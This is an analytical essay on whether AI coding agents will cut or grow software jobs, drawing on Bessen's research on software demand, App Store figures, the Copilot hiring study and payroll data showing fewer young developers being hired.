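The cotton case undercuts two simple claims about agents, because it shows that rising productivity does not have to reduce employment and that a century of job growth does not guarantee another decade of it. Predicting what will happen to software jobs would also require knowing where software is on the curve. In 1974 the Bureau's forecasters thought computing was approaching saturation, and they were wrong by decades. Forecasters who now say that demand for software is almost unlimited could be wrong in the other direction.

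Saturation is also harder to picture for software than for cloth. A mill has to weave every yard it sells, but a software company can write a program once and sell a million copies, so agents mainly cut the cost of creating or changing programs. The limit on jobs is therefore how many different programs and changes people will pay for. There could be plenty of demand left for programs that suit one dental practice or one gift shop, whereas mills didn't have to weave a different kind of cloth for every customer.

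An industry can also add jobs while its original workers lose out. Hand weavers lost their trade as the mills grew. O'Reilly describes Bessen's research on the mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, where wages stayed flat or fell for most of the first fifty years of industrialisation. Factory owners kept much of the gain, and workers and managers needed decades to learn to use the machines well. Factory work took skill too, but the skills were different from those of hand weaving. New factory hands took about as long to reach full pay and productivity as an apprentice weaver took to earn a full craftsman's wage. Similarly, a programmer who loses a job to agents will benefit little from a rise in employment among people who direct agents, unless the programmer becomes one of them.

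Bessen's other historical study traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census to 2010. Most still existed in some form. Some had disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because another technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. He could attribute only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. He concludes that automation nearly always takes over only part of an occupation's work.

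This study is strong evidence that occupations rarely vanish, but weaker evidence that workers are safe, because it counts an occupation that loses nine-tenths of its jobs as a survivor. By that measure, weaving fabric survives in America, with 16,000 production workers, down from more than 300,000. The threat to engineers and product managers is mostly that there will be far fewer of them, and a list of surviving occupations cannot show whether that will happen.

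Bessen limits the whole framework to the ten or twenty years after about 2017 for two reasons, saturated demand and complete automation, which he now also gives for software. He expected automation to be partial because the AI of the time did badly at most of the tasks in a job. Coding agents have since taken over much of the work he would have expected to remain with humans.

### Tools that needed a trained user

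Each of the earlier tools was supposed to open programming to ordinary people, but each still required some training. Managers could read COBOL more easily than machine code, but they had to learn its rules to write it. Users of fourth-generation languages had to learn the commands and how the company's data was organised. Even a website builder has menus to learn, and it offers only the features its makers included. A coding agent accepts a request in the user's own words, even an incomplete one, whereas a compiler rejects incomplete code with an error message.

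When companies wanted more programs in the 1960s or the 1990s, only trained people could write them, so trained people got the jobs. If a dentist's receptionist can get a better website by describing it to an AI agent, demand for software rises but the receptionist does the extra work, perhaps in half an hour. People could then buy or make ten times as much software while the number of software jobs fell. This could not have happened in the textile mills, because customers did not run the looms.

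O'Reilly acknowledges the claim that this time is different but rejects it. He supposes that AI makes programmers ten times as productive and that the number of worthwhile uses for software grows twentyfold, in which case the world would need twice as many programmers. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the twentyfold growth, which he assumes. If the number of uses grew only fivefold, the world would need half as many programmers.

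O'Reilly's better argument is that a breakthrough that lets ordinary people do what specialists did also creates new services that only specialists can build, as the personal computer and then the web did. He also cites Addy Osmani's observation that non-programmers using AI could produce a good demo but got stuck on the last 30% of a complicated program because they could not debug it. That was early in 2025, when coding agents were just arriving. Agents now run the tests and correct most of their own errors, so non-programmers get much further before getting stuck.

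Elevator operators, the one occupation Bessen found to be fully automated, disappeared once passengers could press a button and ride without help. The machine did the driving, and passengers needed no training to do the rest of the job, which was choosing a floor. The comparison with software holds for requests that are just as clear, such as a web page with opening hours and a map. It fails for a request like "sell more group gifts", where the business owner does not yet know what software to ask for.

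## Whether people buy enough more software as it gets cheaper

Even if customers build simple programs themselves, specialists could gain work overall, as long as people want enough additional software that is harder to build. Bessen thinks demand has been high enough so far. In March 2026 he published a comparison of US software output and developer employment, which is consistent with his view but also with a more pessimistic one.

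### Output and productivity since 2003

Bessen measures software output by adjusting the dollar value of software produced with a price index, because software can't be counted in units the way cloth is counted in yards. If sales rise 5% in a year when prices fall 4%, real output grows by about 9% (1.05 / 0.96 ≈ 1.094). He measures productivity as real output per software developer.

Output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, the first three years of ChatGPT. Over the whole period it rose 150%. Bessen calls the recent figures preliminary, and the faster growth has left developers producing only about 6% more than they would have on the old trend. The series ends in 2025, when coding agents became mainstream and the cost of writing code began to fall steeply, so it provides little evidence of how buyers respond to that fall.

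Bessen also reports that real output has grown about 9.3% a year, but doesn't say over which years. If he means 2022 to 2025, the number of developers should have grown by only about 3% a year (1.093 / 1.06 = 1.031), adding roughly 200,000. But he says the country added more than 400,000 after ChatGPT appeared and had 2.5 million in February 2026, which is closer to 5.5% a year.

The 9.3% growth in output makes more sense as an average for 2003 to 2025. Productivity grew about 4.2% a year over that period, so the number of developers would have grown 4.9% a year. At that rate, 2.5 million developers in 2025 implies just under 900,000 in 2003, not far from the 719,000 software engineers in the 2000 census. Output would then have grown faster than 9.3% a year since 2022, because productivity growth of 6.0% and job growth of 5.5% together imply about 12% a year.

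### Why growing output doesn't reveal the elasticity

Bessen infers from these figures that demand for software is elastic enough for better tools to create jobs. If falling prices caused all the growth in output, and prices fell as fast as productivity rose, then output growth of 9.3% and productivity growth of 4.2% would imply an elasticity of about 2.2. At that elasticity, halving the price of software would more than quadruple the amount sold.

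But this calculation gives an elasticity above 1 whenever the number of developers has grown, whatever the reason. Output growing faster than output per developer is the same thing as a growing number of developers. To learn anything about elasticity, one has to separate the effect of lower prices from everything else that made people want software. In approximate yearly growth rates:

output growth = ε × productivity growth + growth in demand for other reasons

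Bessen's figures supply the first and third of these four quantities, and the other two are unknown. If demand would have grown 3% a year at constant prices, the elasticity is about 1.4. If it would have grown 6% a year, the elasticity is about 0.75, which means that cheaper software by itself reduced the number of jobs, but other causes added more jobs than were lost. The dividing line is 4.9% a year, the rate at which the number of developers grew.

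Demand for software could plausibly grow 5 or 6% a year for reasons other than falling prices. After Apple opened its App Store in 2008, shops and banks needed phone apps that they had not needed before, and they would have wanted them even if programmers had become no more productive.

The distinction matters for forecasts because the other causes of growing demand take time. If demand grows 6% a year regardless of price, the elasticity is 0.75 and productivity rises 4.2% a year, the number of developers grows by nearly 5% a year. If agents instead double output per developer in three years, the number of developers stays flat over that period, and if they triple it, about a tenth of the jobs disappear. Bessen asks why an improvement of only 50% from AI wouldn't add jobs when a 150% improvement did. One possible answer is that the 150% improvement took 22 years, which gave demand time to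 grow for other reasons.

The price index adds more uncertainty. When a photo editor still costs $20 a month but does more than it did last year, statisticians have to decide how much of the improvement to treat as a price cut. An index that misses a percentage point of improvement each year understates both output growth and productivity growth by about a point. Bessen cites two other studies that found comparable price declines, which gives the index some support, but all such work relies on judgement to put a price on quality. The series also starts from dollar sales, so a free program adds nothing to it, however many people use it.

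A good estimate would compare sales of the kinds of software that agents have made much cheaper with sales of the kinds they have hardly affected. Bessen's totals for the whole industry don't allow this comparison. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more direct but patchier.

### Many more apps, hardly more downloads

People can buy more software only if developers finish more of it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who had adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. By the time developers had autonomous agents, the tools had raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, which fits the earlier example of code that is written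 faster but then waits for review. Imas adds, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that work done without AI may even take longer if a company doesn't reorganise to handle the greater volume.

Each release now contains more than twice as many changes as before (2.8 divided by 1.3). This could mean developers are making more elaborate products, which would fit the competition argument. It could also mean agents save their work in smaller pieces or write a lot of unneeded code.

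The increase in new software is easier to see in Apple's App Store, where amateurs can publish as well as companies. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* cites estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that the number of new apps each year fell 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose 30% in 2025, to nearly 600,000. A New York Times article reprinted in the Star, *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), reports that the number doubled in the first half of 2026, to about 560,000. At that rate, the 2026 total would be well above the record of about 890,000 set in 2016.

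Downloads grew only 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026, when they totaled 17.6 billion. Even if all the extra downloads in those six months had gone to the roughly 280,000 extra apps, each app would have averaged about 1,200.

Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago whom The Star describes, had a similar experience. He had never made a mobile app. His first, a news reader, took seven weeks to build and prepare for the store, and it had 1,300 downloads and made about $500. A scrapbooking app took about a week, and it had 20,000 downloads and made $3,000. At Welsh's price of $1,200 a day, an engineer would cost $42,000 for seven working weeks and $6,000 for one. Neither app earned that much, so under the old costs probably neither would exist. Agents have made it possible to build such apps, which earn little for now.

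Most people already downloaded apps for free, so cheaper development couldn't lower the download price much. Time limits app use. *State of Mobile 2026 Report Shows AI Chatbot, Search and Assistant Growth*, an article from Ng's DeepLearning.AI, gives Sensor Tower's averages for 2025 as 3.6 hours a day on mobile apps and 34 apps a month. A new app mostly has to replace one that people already use.

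By contrast, consumer spending in apps other than games rose 21% in 2025, to $85.6 billion, while spending on games hardly rose, according to Dubach's *Where mobile money goes now*. Much of that growth came from AI assistants. People will therefore pay for a product that does something new, which supports Bessen's point that technology raises demand through better products as well as lower prices. But there is little evidence here that the hundreds of thousands of small apps benefited.

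So far, the App Store offers little support for the claim that cheap development leads makers to build more complex products. The easiest response has been to release a larger number of simple ones, which Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store until 2016, describes as "stuff that somebody might use once". A company can't earn enough from such apps to pay its employees, so the claim could still hold for firms even if it fails for hobbyists.

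### What businesses spend, and what they build themselves

Businesses are a better test, because they buy most of the expensive software. American business investment in software grew at an annual rate of 9.6% between July and September 2026, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026), an Associated Press report. Investment in information processing equipment, which includes computers, grew 37.4%. These are first estimates. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has since raised its estimate of overall economic growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), and it may have revised the software figure too.

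The 9.6% is almost the same as Bessen's 9.3%, though the two measures only partly overlap (business investment leaves out the apps consumers buy) and one quarter is a short time. Agents had been writing a large share of the code at leading companies for months, yet business demand for software was growing at about its usual pace. Demand might have collapsed if customers were replacing their suppliers with home-made tools on a large scale, and it should have jumped if the price had dropped sharply and the elasticity were near 2. Perhaps prices haven't dropped much yet, because suppliers keep the savings or because the cost of finished software has fallen far less than the cost of code.

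Many people claim that customers have begun to build software they used to buy. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, an article for the news site 404 Media, quotes Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open source software, as hearing from engineers "that software-as-a-service is dying as a business model". Koebler also reports that developers and small firms selling this kind of software, which customers rent by subscription, see their job opportunities disappearing. These are impressions from people with reason to worry, and Koebler gives no figures for cancelled subscriptions.

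Some customers may get most of the benefit without building anything. At a conference held by Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, business attendees told TechTarget that companies could threaten to switch to Claude Design, Anthropic's design tool, when they renew their Adobe contracts. Claude Design is not close to matching Adobe's features, but if the threat works, Adobe's price falls and the customer buys the same amount as before, which is a case of inelastic demand.

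When customers build their own tools, Bessen's series can fall even though there is more software. Suppose a firm rents a returns-tracking program to 1,000 gift shops, and then an employee at each shop spends an afternoon describing a similar program to an agent, which builds it. There are now 1,000 programs in place of one, each a little better suited to its shop, but the series would record a fall in output because the shops have cancelled their subscriptions.

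Home-made tools also weaken the complexity argument at the lower end of the market. The supplier could add features, but the shops left because they needed only a few of the existing ones. More features might still keep large customers with unusual needs.

### Copying Photoshop and Word

In October 2026 one developer released free substitutes for seven Adobe programs, and then for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The originals cost hundreds of dollars a year. TechSpot's *The developer who cloned Photoshop using AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all the substitutes. Koebler calls the many Adobe and Microsoft Office clones that appeared that month "mostly-functional".

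The developer of the AI-built Adobe clones claimed less for them once people tried to use them. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) recounts that the developer first forecast nearly complete parity with Adobe within a month, then admitted that the project was "not anywhere close to ready". The project's roadmap rates PhotoCraft, the Photoshop substitute, as 45% ready for real work and estimates that full parity would take another 2,300 to 4,100 hours of agents' work. Twenty agents running day and night would finish that in five to nine days if the work divides neatly and the estimate is right, though the developer's earlier forecast is a reason to doubt the estimate.

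*ArtCraft review* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's test of the suite, found that PhotoCraft could do basic and moderate image editing and that the drawing program was good enough for ordinary jobs. However, a professional designer who receives a complicated Photoshop file from a client may not be able to open it with everything intact. The video-effects and page-layout programs have many of the familiar commands, but core professional tasks still fail in them. The developer has since changed the scoring method so that a command counts for less if it behaves differently from Adobe's.

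The competition argument's premise that rivals can copy features quickly holds up well, since one person with agents reproduced in weeks a large part of what Adobe's customers see on the screen. For now, Adobe is protected by the complexity of decades of file formats and odd cases that professionals depend on. That gives firms a reason to make products dependable under heavy use, which needs engineers and testers at least as much as people who think up new features.

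Agents also need the least human direction when they are copying something. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) makes this point about decompilation, which means rebuilding a program's source code from the finished program. An agent can compare its attempt with the original and keep correcting it. Cloning is similar, because Photoshop already defines what each button should do, and nobody has to translate a business goal into a specification. The speed of the clones is therefore weak evidence about how fast agents could produce something new. It does suggest that products in established categories will need less of this translation, and that the need will survive mainly where there is nothing to copy.

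Copying can reduce the reward for making new products. 404 Media's *AI Made Cloning Games Easier Than Ever* describes how people used generative AI to clone game developer Holmér's idea. Lucas Pope, who made the game Papers, Please, said on a podcast in April that he doesn't feel comfortable sharing much about his current work, in case somebody copies it with AI. Small makers who expect this may show less, release later or give up on an idea. Competition would then produce fewer new products, whereas the usual argument predicts more ambitious ones.

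### Signs that demand is filling up

The most useful figure to watch is total dollar spending, unadjusted for price changes. As prices fall, spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if the elasticity is below 1. If Adobe cut its prices by a third and sold 22% more subscriptions, customers would spend about 19% less. Dollar spending also needs no price index, so it avoids the hardest part of Bessen's measurement. Growth for other reasons can still hide the effect for a while, so a category that agents have made much cheaper, such as simple business websites, would give a clearer signal than software as a whole.

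Real software output growing more slowly than output per developer would be another sign that demand isn't keeping up, but it would come late, because the number of developers would already be falling. Contract renewals could show this sooner. Customers who renew at a lower price would spend the savings on more software if they still had many unmet needs, and would otherwise keep the money.

The supply of phone apps has soared while their use has stayed flat, a sign that demand isn't keeping up. This is less alarming for business software, because a program can run all night without taking up anyone's attention. A company such as the gift shop would see the equivalent sign if even the proposed features that cost almost nothing to build weren't worth the confusion they would cause at the checkout.

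If customers built their own tools, software sales would fall while the number of programs in use kept rising, so falling sales alone wouldn't prove that people had all the software they wanted. The shift would hurt software sellers, but there could still be work for people who can repair many slightly different homemade tools, such as returns trackers.

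## Software jobs since AI coding tools arrived

Bessen counts 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. That growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is already eliminating software jobs on a large scale. But the total doesn't show who got the jobs, and most of the bad news concerns people who were looking for their first software job.

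The total is also uncertain. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) includes a table showing that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers found 1.69 million software developers in 2025. Bessen doesn't name his survey, but his figure is monthly, so it probably comes from the household survey, in which people describe their own jobs. The two counts differ by about 800,000, which is twice the increase since 2022, so small changes in how people describe their work could explain part of that increase. As in the 1990s, some of the new developers may be programmers with a new title.

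### A natural experiment with GitHub Copilot

Raymond, an economist at MIT, and Dillon, of Microsoft Research, studied how firms' hiring changed when they bought GitHub Copilot. Copilot suggests code as a developer types, and it answers questions in a chat window. The version for large companies went on sale in January 2023.

Simply comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't is misleading because the buyers were already different. They averaged 10,754 employees, against 4,218 at the other firms, and their software engineering staff had grown much faster in the year to September 2022. From before ChatGPT's release to after it, the buyers' technical hiring fell by about 10% relative to the other firms, while their technical headcount rose by about 7%. A hiring boom at the buyers in 2021 explains much of both results, so neither shows on its own that AI destroyed or created jobs.

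Raymond and Dillon used GitHub's contract calendar because it led some firms to buy Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to hiring. All 5,414 firms in the study already paid GitHub to store and manage their code, and each had a regular date for reviewing that contract. At large companies, legal, security and finance staff must approve software before developers can install it, which is much easier when those staff are already meeting about GitHub. GitHub had fixed the review dates before the company version of Copilot existed, so a firm with a review in February 2023 and one with a review in November differed mainly in when they got a convenient chance to buy it.

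A year after their review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. They were also hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than those firms, a group that includes software, data, testing and infrastructure engineers.

That 7.6% is an average over every firm that reached its review, including those that would have bought Copilot anyway and those that never did. If reviews affect hiring only by leading firms to buy Copilot, the whole drop must come from the one firm in five or so that bought it because of the review. The drop at those firms must then be about five times as large. In the study's quarterly figures, the average change in hiring is −0.073 in logarithms and the rise in adoption is 0.215, so the effect of adopting is

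−0.073 / 0.215 = −0.340

Since e^(−0.340) is about 0.71, these firms hired 29% fewer technical people per quarter than they otherwise would have. (Hiring settled at a level 29% lower. It did not fall by another 29% every quarter.)

Dividing by a small number also magnifies the uncertainty, as the last column of this table shows.

| Hiring of | Change a year after a contract review | Estimated change at firms that adopted because of the review | 95% range for that estimate |
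|---|---|---|---|
| All technical workers | −7% | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −10% | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −3% | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +5% | +24% | −22% to +122% |

The ranges for the 29% and the 40% both include zero, though only barely for junior engineers, so the evidence for the exact size of the fall in hiring is weak. The evidence that hiring fell at all is stronger, because the 7.6% monthly drop and the 10% quarterly drop for juniors are statistically significant before the division.

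Departures rose by 2.9%, which is not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%, so there is little sign that firms pushed people out. Technical job postings fell by about 14%, a borderline significant result, and firms took no longer to fill them. This fits Tunguz's prediction that some jobs would never be posted. Total headcount barely moved because the drop in hiring was small relative to existing staff. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so hiring 7.6% fewer means 16 fewer people over a year, or 2% of the technical staff.

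Raymond and Dillon tested their result in several ways. Contract reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely cause. Firms with early reviews were larger, but allowing for different trends by size and industry hardly changed the estimates. They also pretended that the reviews had happened a year earlier, before Copilot was available, and found no significant effect. This last test is limited because it follows hiring for only two quarters, and the real effect showed up mostly in the third and fourth. At two quarters, the estimated drop was about 3% for the pretend reviews and 5% for the real ones, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

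The hiring data come mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and when a reviewer checked 100 of the automatic matches between GitHub customers and employers, 17 were wrong. Errors like these usually make a real effect harder to detect rather than create a false one. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so it has a financial interest in the results, though a finding that its customers hire fewer beginners would not obviously help sales.

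### Why juniors and not everyone

Only the combination of a coding-heavy job and a junior worker predicted the fall in hiring. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to score how much of each job was coding, based on job descriptions from before Copilot. Software engineering scored 47%, followed by application development, data engineering and testing, while infrastructure, security, systems and hardware design engineers scored below 20%. After a review, junior hiring fell in all four coding-heavy roles and rose in the other four, though the estimates for single roles are noisy. Hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern. They calculate that Copilot cut the share of junior technical hires going into coding-heavy roles from 72% to 52%.

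They use a simple identity to think about the reasons. The labour a firm needs from one group of workers is

L = m × T / a

where T is the total amount of software work, m is the group's share of it and a is how much work each person gets through. Suppose Copilot leads a firm to take on 20% more software work and makes everyone 30% more productive. If experienced engineers also take over some of the juniors' work, so that their share rises from 60% to 65%, the firm needs exactly as many of them as before (1.083 × 1.2 / 1.3 = 1). It needs 19% fewer juniors.

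Software work has grown equally for junior and experienced engineers, so that growth can't explain why their hiring diverged. Either Copilot saves more labour on juniors' tasks, or firms have moved those tasks to experienced staff. Raymond and Dillon think a junior's coding is easier to separate from the rest of the job. A firm can specify a small function, hand it over and check it, while an experienced engineer's coding comes with system design, knowledge of the business and responsibility towards other teams.

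This complicates the argument that cheaper software creates jobs. The firms may well have built more software, but the study can't measure how much, and any extra work did not go to junior workers.

Firms also became choosier about experienced engineers. New hires in these positions had about 1.3 more years since their first degree than before, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. External hiring fell by about 13%, while internal hiring did not change significantly. So an experienced engineer who wants to move to another company has fewer openings, even if experienced hiring overall has not changed.

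There was no sign that Copilot helped firms move work abroad, either. Estimated technical hiring fell slightly more in India than at home, but the estimates are too imprecise to support a firmer conclusion. The well-defined tasks that firms once sent overseas may be the easiest for an assistant to take over.

### Young workers on the payroll

The Copilot study covers large, established companies and ends in June 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers a wider group of workers up to June 2026. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other businesses, on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month.

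They sort occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure, an earlier study's estimate of the share of each occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service agents, and the least exposed includes cleaners, warehouse labourers and plumbers.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment rose by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed group.

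The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Departures of young people from the most exposed occupations fell at least as much as departures from the least exposed, whereas layoffs would have raised them. The gap was largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude to learn or to improve their own drafts.

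Brynjolfsson and colleagues also chart software developers separately by age, and name software development among the jobs in which early-career employment has fallen substantially. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, reports that junior developers' employment in September 2025 was 20% below its late-2022 peak. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites nearly the same fall from Stanford's AI Index for developers aged 22 to 25, while the number of older developers grew by 6 to 12%. These figures probably all come from the same payroll records, so they don't confirm one another, but they suggest that young developers have done worse than young people in occupations exposed to AI generally.

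The base salaries of young developers who found work grew somewhat faster than those of older developers for a while after ChatGPT appeared, perhaps because firms had stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners. Base salary leaves out bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in software.

### How much of the payroll gap is due to AI

In a summary of the August paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists write that they "cannot yet answer that question definitively".

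Education is the most serious alternative explanation. AI-exposed occupations employ many more graduates. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed halves narrows from 18 percentage points to 9. In another version of the sample, it shrinks from 19 to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. If the pandemic left graduates less prepared, this would be the right comparison, and AI would explain much less of the gap. But AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. Payroll data alone cannot separate these explanations.

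Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, when office workers could work from home, and young people's employment in them rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has fallen about 30 points since mid-2020, which reversed the boom and left it about 17 points below its 2018 and 2019 level. The decline has continued for more than three years since young workers in exposed jobs returned to that level in late 2022, when a return to normal should have ended.

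ADP's payroll sample is not typical of the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, it shows a gap of 13 points, while the American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of about 2 points, small enough to be chance. The difference matters less for software than for most other work, because in professional, information and financial services, which include software companies, the gap is 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the government survey. The two sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration.

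Leaving out all computer occupations hardly changes the gap, so a slump confined to technology jobs can't fully explain it. That makes AI a more plausible cause, since it affects many kinds of office work, but the cause could also be something else that affects young office workers in general. Remote work is one candidate, because beginners are harder to train at a distance.

### Studies that find little effect

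Some researchers have found almost no effect of AI on employment. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to Danish employment records for eleven occupations exposed to AI, including software development, and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. In 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab compared changes in America's mix of occupations with those that followed the arrival of computers and the internet, and found no clear sign of disruption.

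Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the Yale work as agreeing with their own finding that AI has not caused widespread job losses. The results are compatible because a change in hiring takes years to show up in total employment. Suppose an occupation hires 50,000 22-year-olds a year and everyone stays for 40 years. It has 2 million workers, 200,000 of them aged 22 to 25. If employers cut hiring by a fifth, after four years the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls 20%, to 160,000, but the whole occupation shrinks only 2%, to 1.96 million. If an extra 50,000 experienced people moved in from other occupations, the total would grow instead.

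The number of developers can therefore rise by 400,000 while the number of young ones falls sharply. Employment can also keep growing despite less hiring if fewer people leave. A firm that hires 55 people a quarter and loses 45 grows by ten, and it still grows by ten if it later hires 39 and loses 29. Hiring and departure rates have both fallen across the American economy since 2022, which is comfortable for people who have a job but hard on those looking for their first.

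Given the Danish and Yale results, it is still hard to argue that AI had substantially cut employment or pay for exposed workers as a whole by 2025. But much of what they cover happened when AI meant a chatbot in a browser, and the youngest workers are too small a share of most occupations to change the averages much.

Firms can also change the work within jobs without changing how many jobs there are, and studies that count people by occupation can't detect this. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) scored more than nine million American job postings from 2021 to mid-2025 by how much of the work AI could speed up. The average score rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, just over half of the decline came from firms advertising fewer of the exposed kinds of job, and about 40% came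 from firms rewriting the tasks within the same kinds of job. For senior postings, the change in which jobs firms advertised contributed much more than the rewriting did. Beginners faced both fewer openings of some types and different work in the ones that remained.

Results for one firm don't carry over directly to the economy. Raymond and Dillon point out that a graduate whom a large bank would once have hired may find work at a smaller company, so total hiring could fall by less than their estimates imply. It could also fall by more if firms with Copilot win business from rivals, who then hire fewer people.

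### Interest rates and the boom before ChatGPT

Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. This was eight months before ChatGPT was released and ten months before companies could buy Copilot. Over the previous year, the firms in the Copilot study had raised their technical hiring from 2.5% of their technical staff a month to 3.0%. Firms that had hired too many people in 2021 would have cut back with or without AI. A 2022 change in tax law added to the pressure to cut back, because companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money.

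The best evidence that these causes mattered comes from firms that didn't buy Copilot during the study. Their monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Copilot can't have contributed to that decline, though other AI tools may have.

Raymond and Dillon estimate how much of the hiring slump Copilot explains. Between 2022 and 2024, technical hiring at the average firm dropped from 55 people a quarter to 39. If they apply the average effect of a contract review to every firm, Copilot accounts for 1.7 of the 16-hire drop, or 10%. If they count only the firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, it accounts for about 3, or 19%. If they assume that every firm with Copilot cut hiring as much as those firms did, it accounts for about 8, or 51%, which still leaves about half the slump to other causes. The last assumption is generous, since the firms that bought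 Copilot without being prompted by a review were growing fast and may have reacted differently.

Higher interest rates explain the difference between younger and older workers much less well. The payroll gap barely changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, though the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. The gap also kept widening as rates peaked and then fell. Firms usually cut junior hiring first in a downturn, but a downturn would not normally hit junior software engineers while sparing junior infrastructure engineers.

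### What changed once agents arrived

The Copilot that firms bought during the study didn't build whole features and run the tests, as agents do. Anthropic didn't include Claude Code in its business plans for large companies until August 2025, two months after the study's data end. The estimates of 29% and 40% therefore apply to an assistant much weaker than today's agents. Raymond and Dillon think agents could deepen the effect or extend it to more experienced engineers. They also think firms might start hiring juniors again if they made the early cuts because they expected too much of AI.

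Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that American postings for software developers rose almost 15% between Claude Code's launch in February 2025 and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7%. Software's share of postings also rose in most of the other large economies it examined, but not in Germany or France.

Software postings rose from a very low starting point, going from about 63 to 72.5 on an index where February 2020 is 100. They were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level, while postings overall were back to about the same level. Software postings would have to rise another 38% to recover fully. Indeed (2026), whose daily index the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes, put the figure at 72.1 on 1 May, so it changed little in the weeks before June.

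Senior roles accounted for 71% of the rise in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, and the two groups overlap. This fits the Copilot study's finding that firms still want experienced engineers. It doesn't prove that junior postings did worse, because Indeed Hiring Lab doesn't report what share of postings were senior in May 2025. If that share was already about 71%, junior and senior postings grew at about the same rate.

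The timing is suggestive, but other factors could explain the rebound. Employers may be partly reversing cuts that went too far after 2022. Some of the rebound probably comes from the boom in AI investment, since companies that raise money to build AI products need engineers whether or not agents make them faster. Other AI-exposed occupations rebounded too, including ones where coding agents do little of the work, which suggests a broader cause than Claude Code. Postings are also an imperfect guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI makes job adverts easier to write, which leads employers to post jobs they are less intent on filling.

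The payroll data show no sign that agents sharply accelerated the decline for beginners by June 2026. The gap for young workers in exposed occupations was 15% in July 2025, thirty-two months after ChatGPT appeared, so it had grown by just under half a point a month. Over the next eleven months, when agents were spreading quickly, it grew by another four points, or a little over a third of a point a month. The figures are rounded and cover many occupations besides software, so the slight slowdown means little, but a sharp acceleration would have been visible.

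The rebound fits better with the view that cheaper software creates work for experienced people than with the view that AI removes engineers. Real software output was growing at over 9% a year before agents became common, and employers who want more software and have agents to write the code may look first for people who can direct and check the agents.

### The cost of not hiring beginners

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* points out that firms used to give new graduates small fixes, routine features and the first outlines of larger ones, and that AI takes over these tasks most easily. A developer who starts in 2025 would not normally be responsible for system design until 2030 to 2035, so any damage to how engineers are trained will stay hidden until then.

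On this account, having beginners write specifications instead would not solve the problem, because writing a precise specification already requires a deep understanding of how software behaves. A graduate who has never seen a refund fail halfway through is unlikely to write the clause that covers that case.

Each employer has little incentive to fix this alone. Suppose the online shop spends two years training a graduate who then leaves for a competitor. The shop has paid for the training, and the small jobs that used to cover part of the cost now go to an agent. Recruiting someone with eight years' experience is cheaper, and every other firm can make the same calculation. In the earlier example, employers who take in 40,000 beginners a year instead of 50,000 have 100,000 fewer engineers with up to ten years' experience after a decade. That shortfall may not matter if agents need less supervision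 by then. But if they still need people who can read the refund code, experienced engineers will be scarce and expensive, and training more will take another decade.

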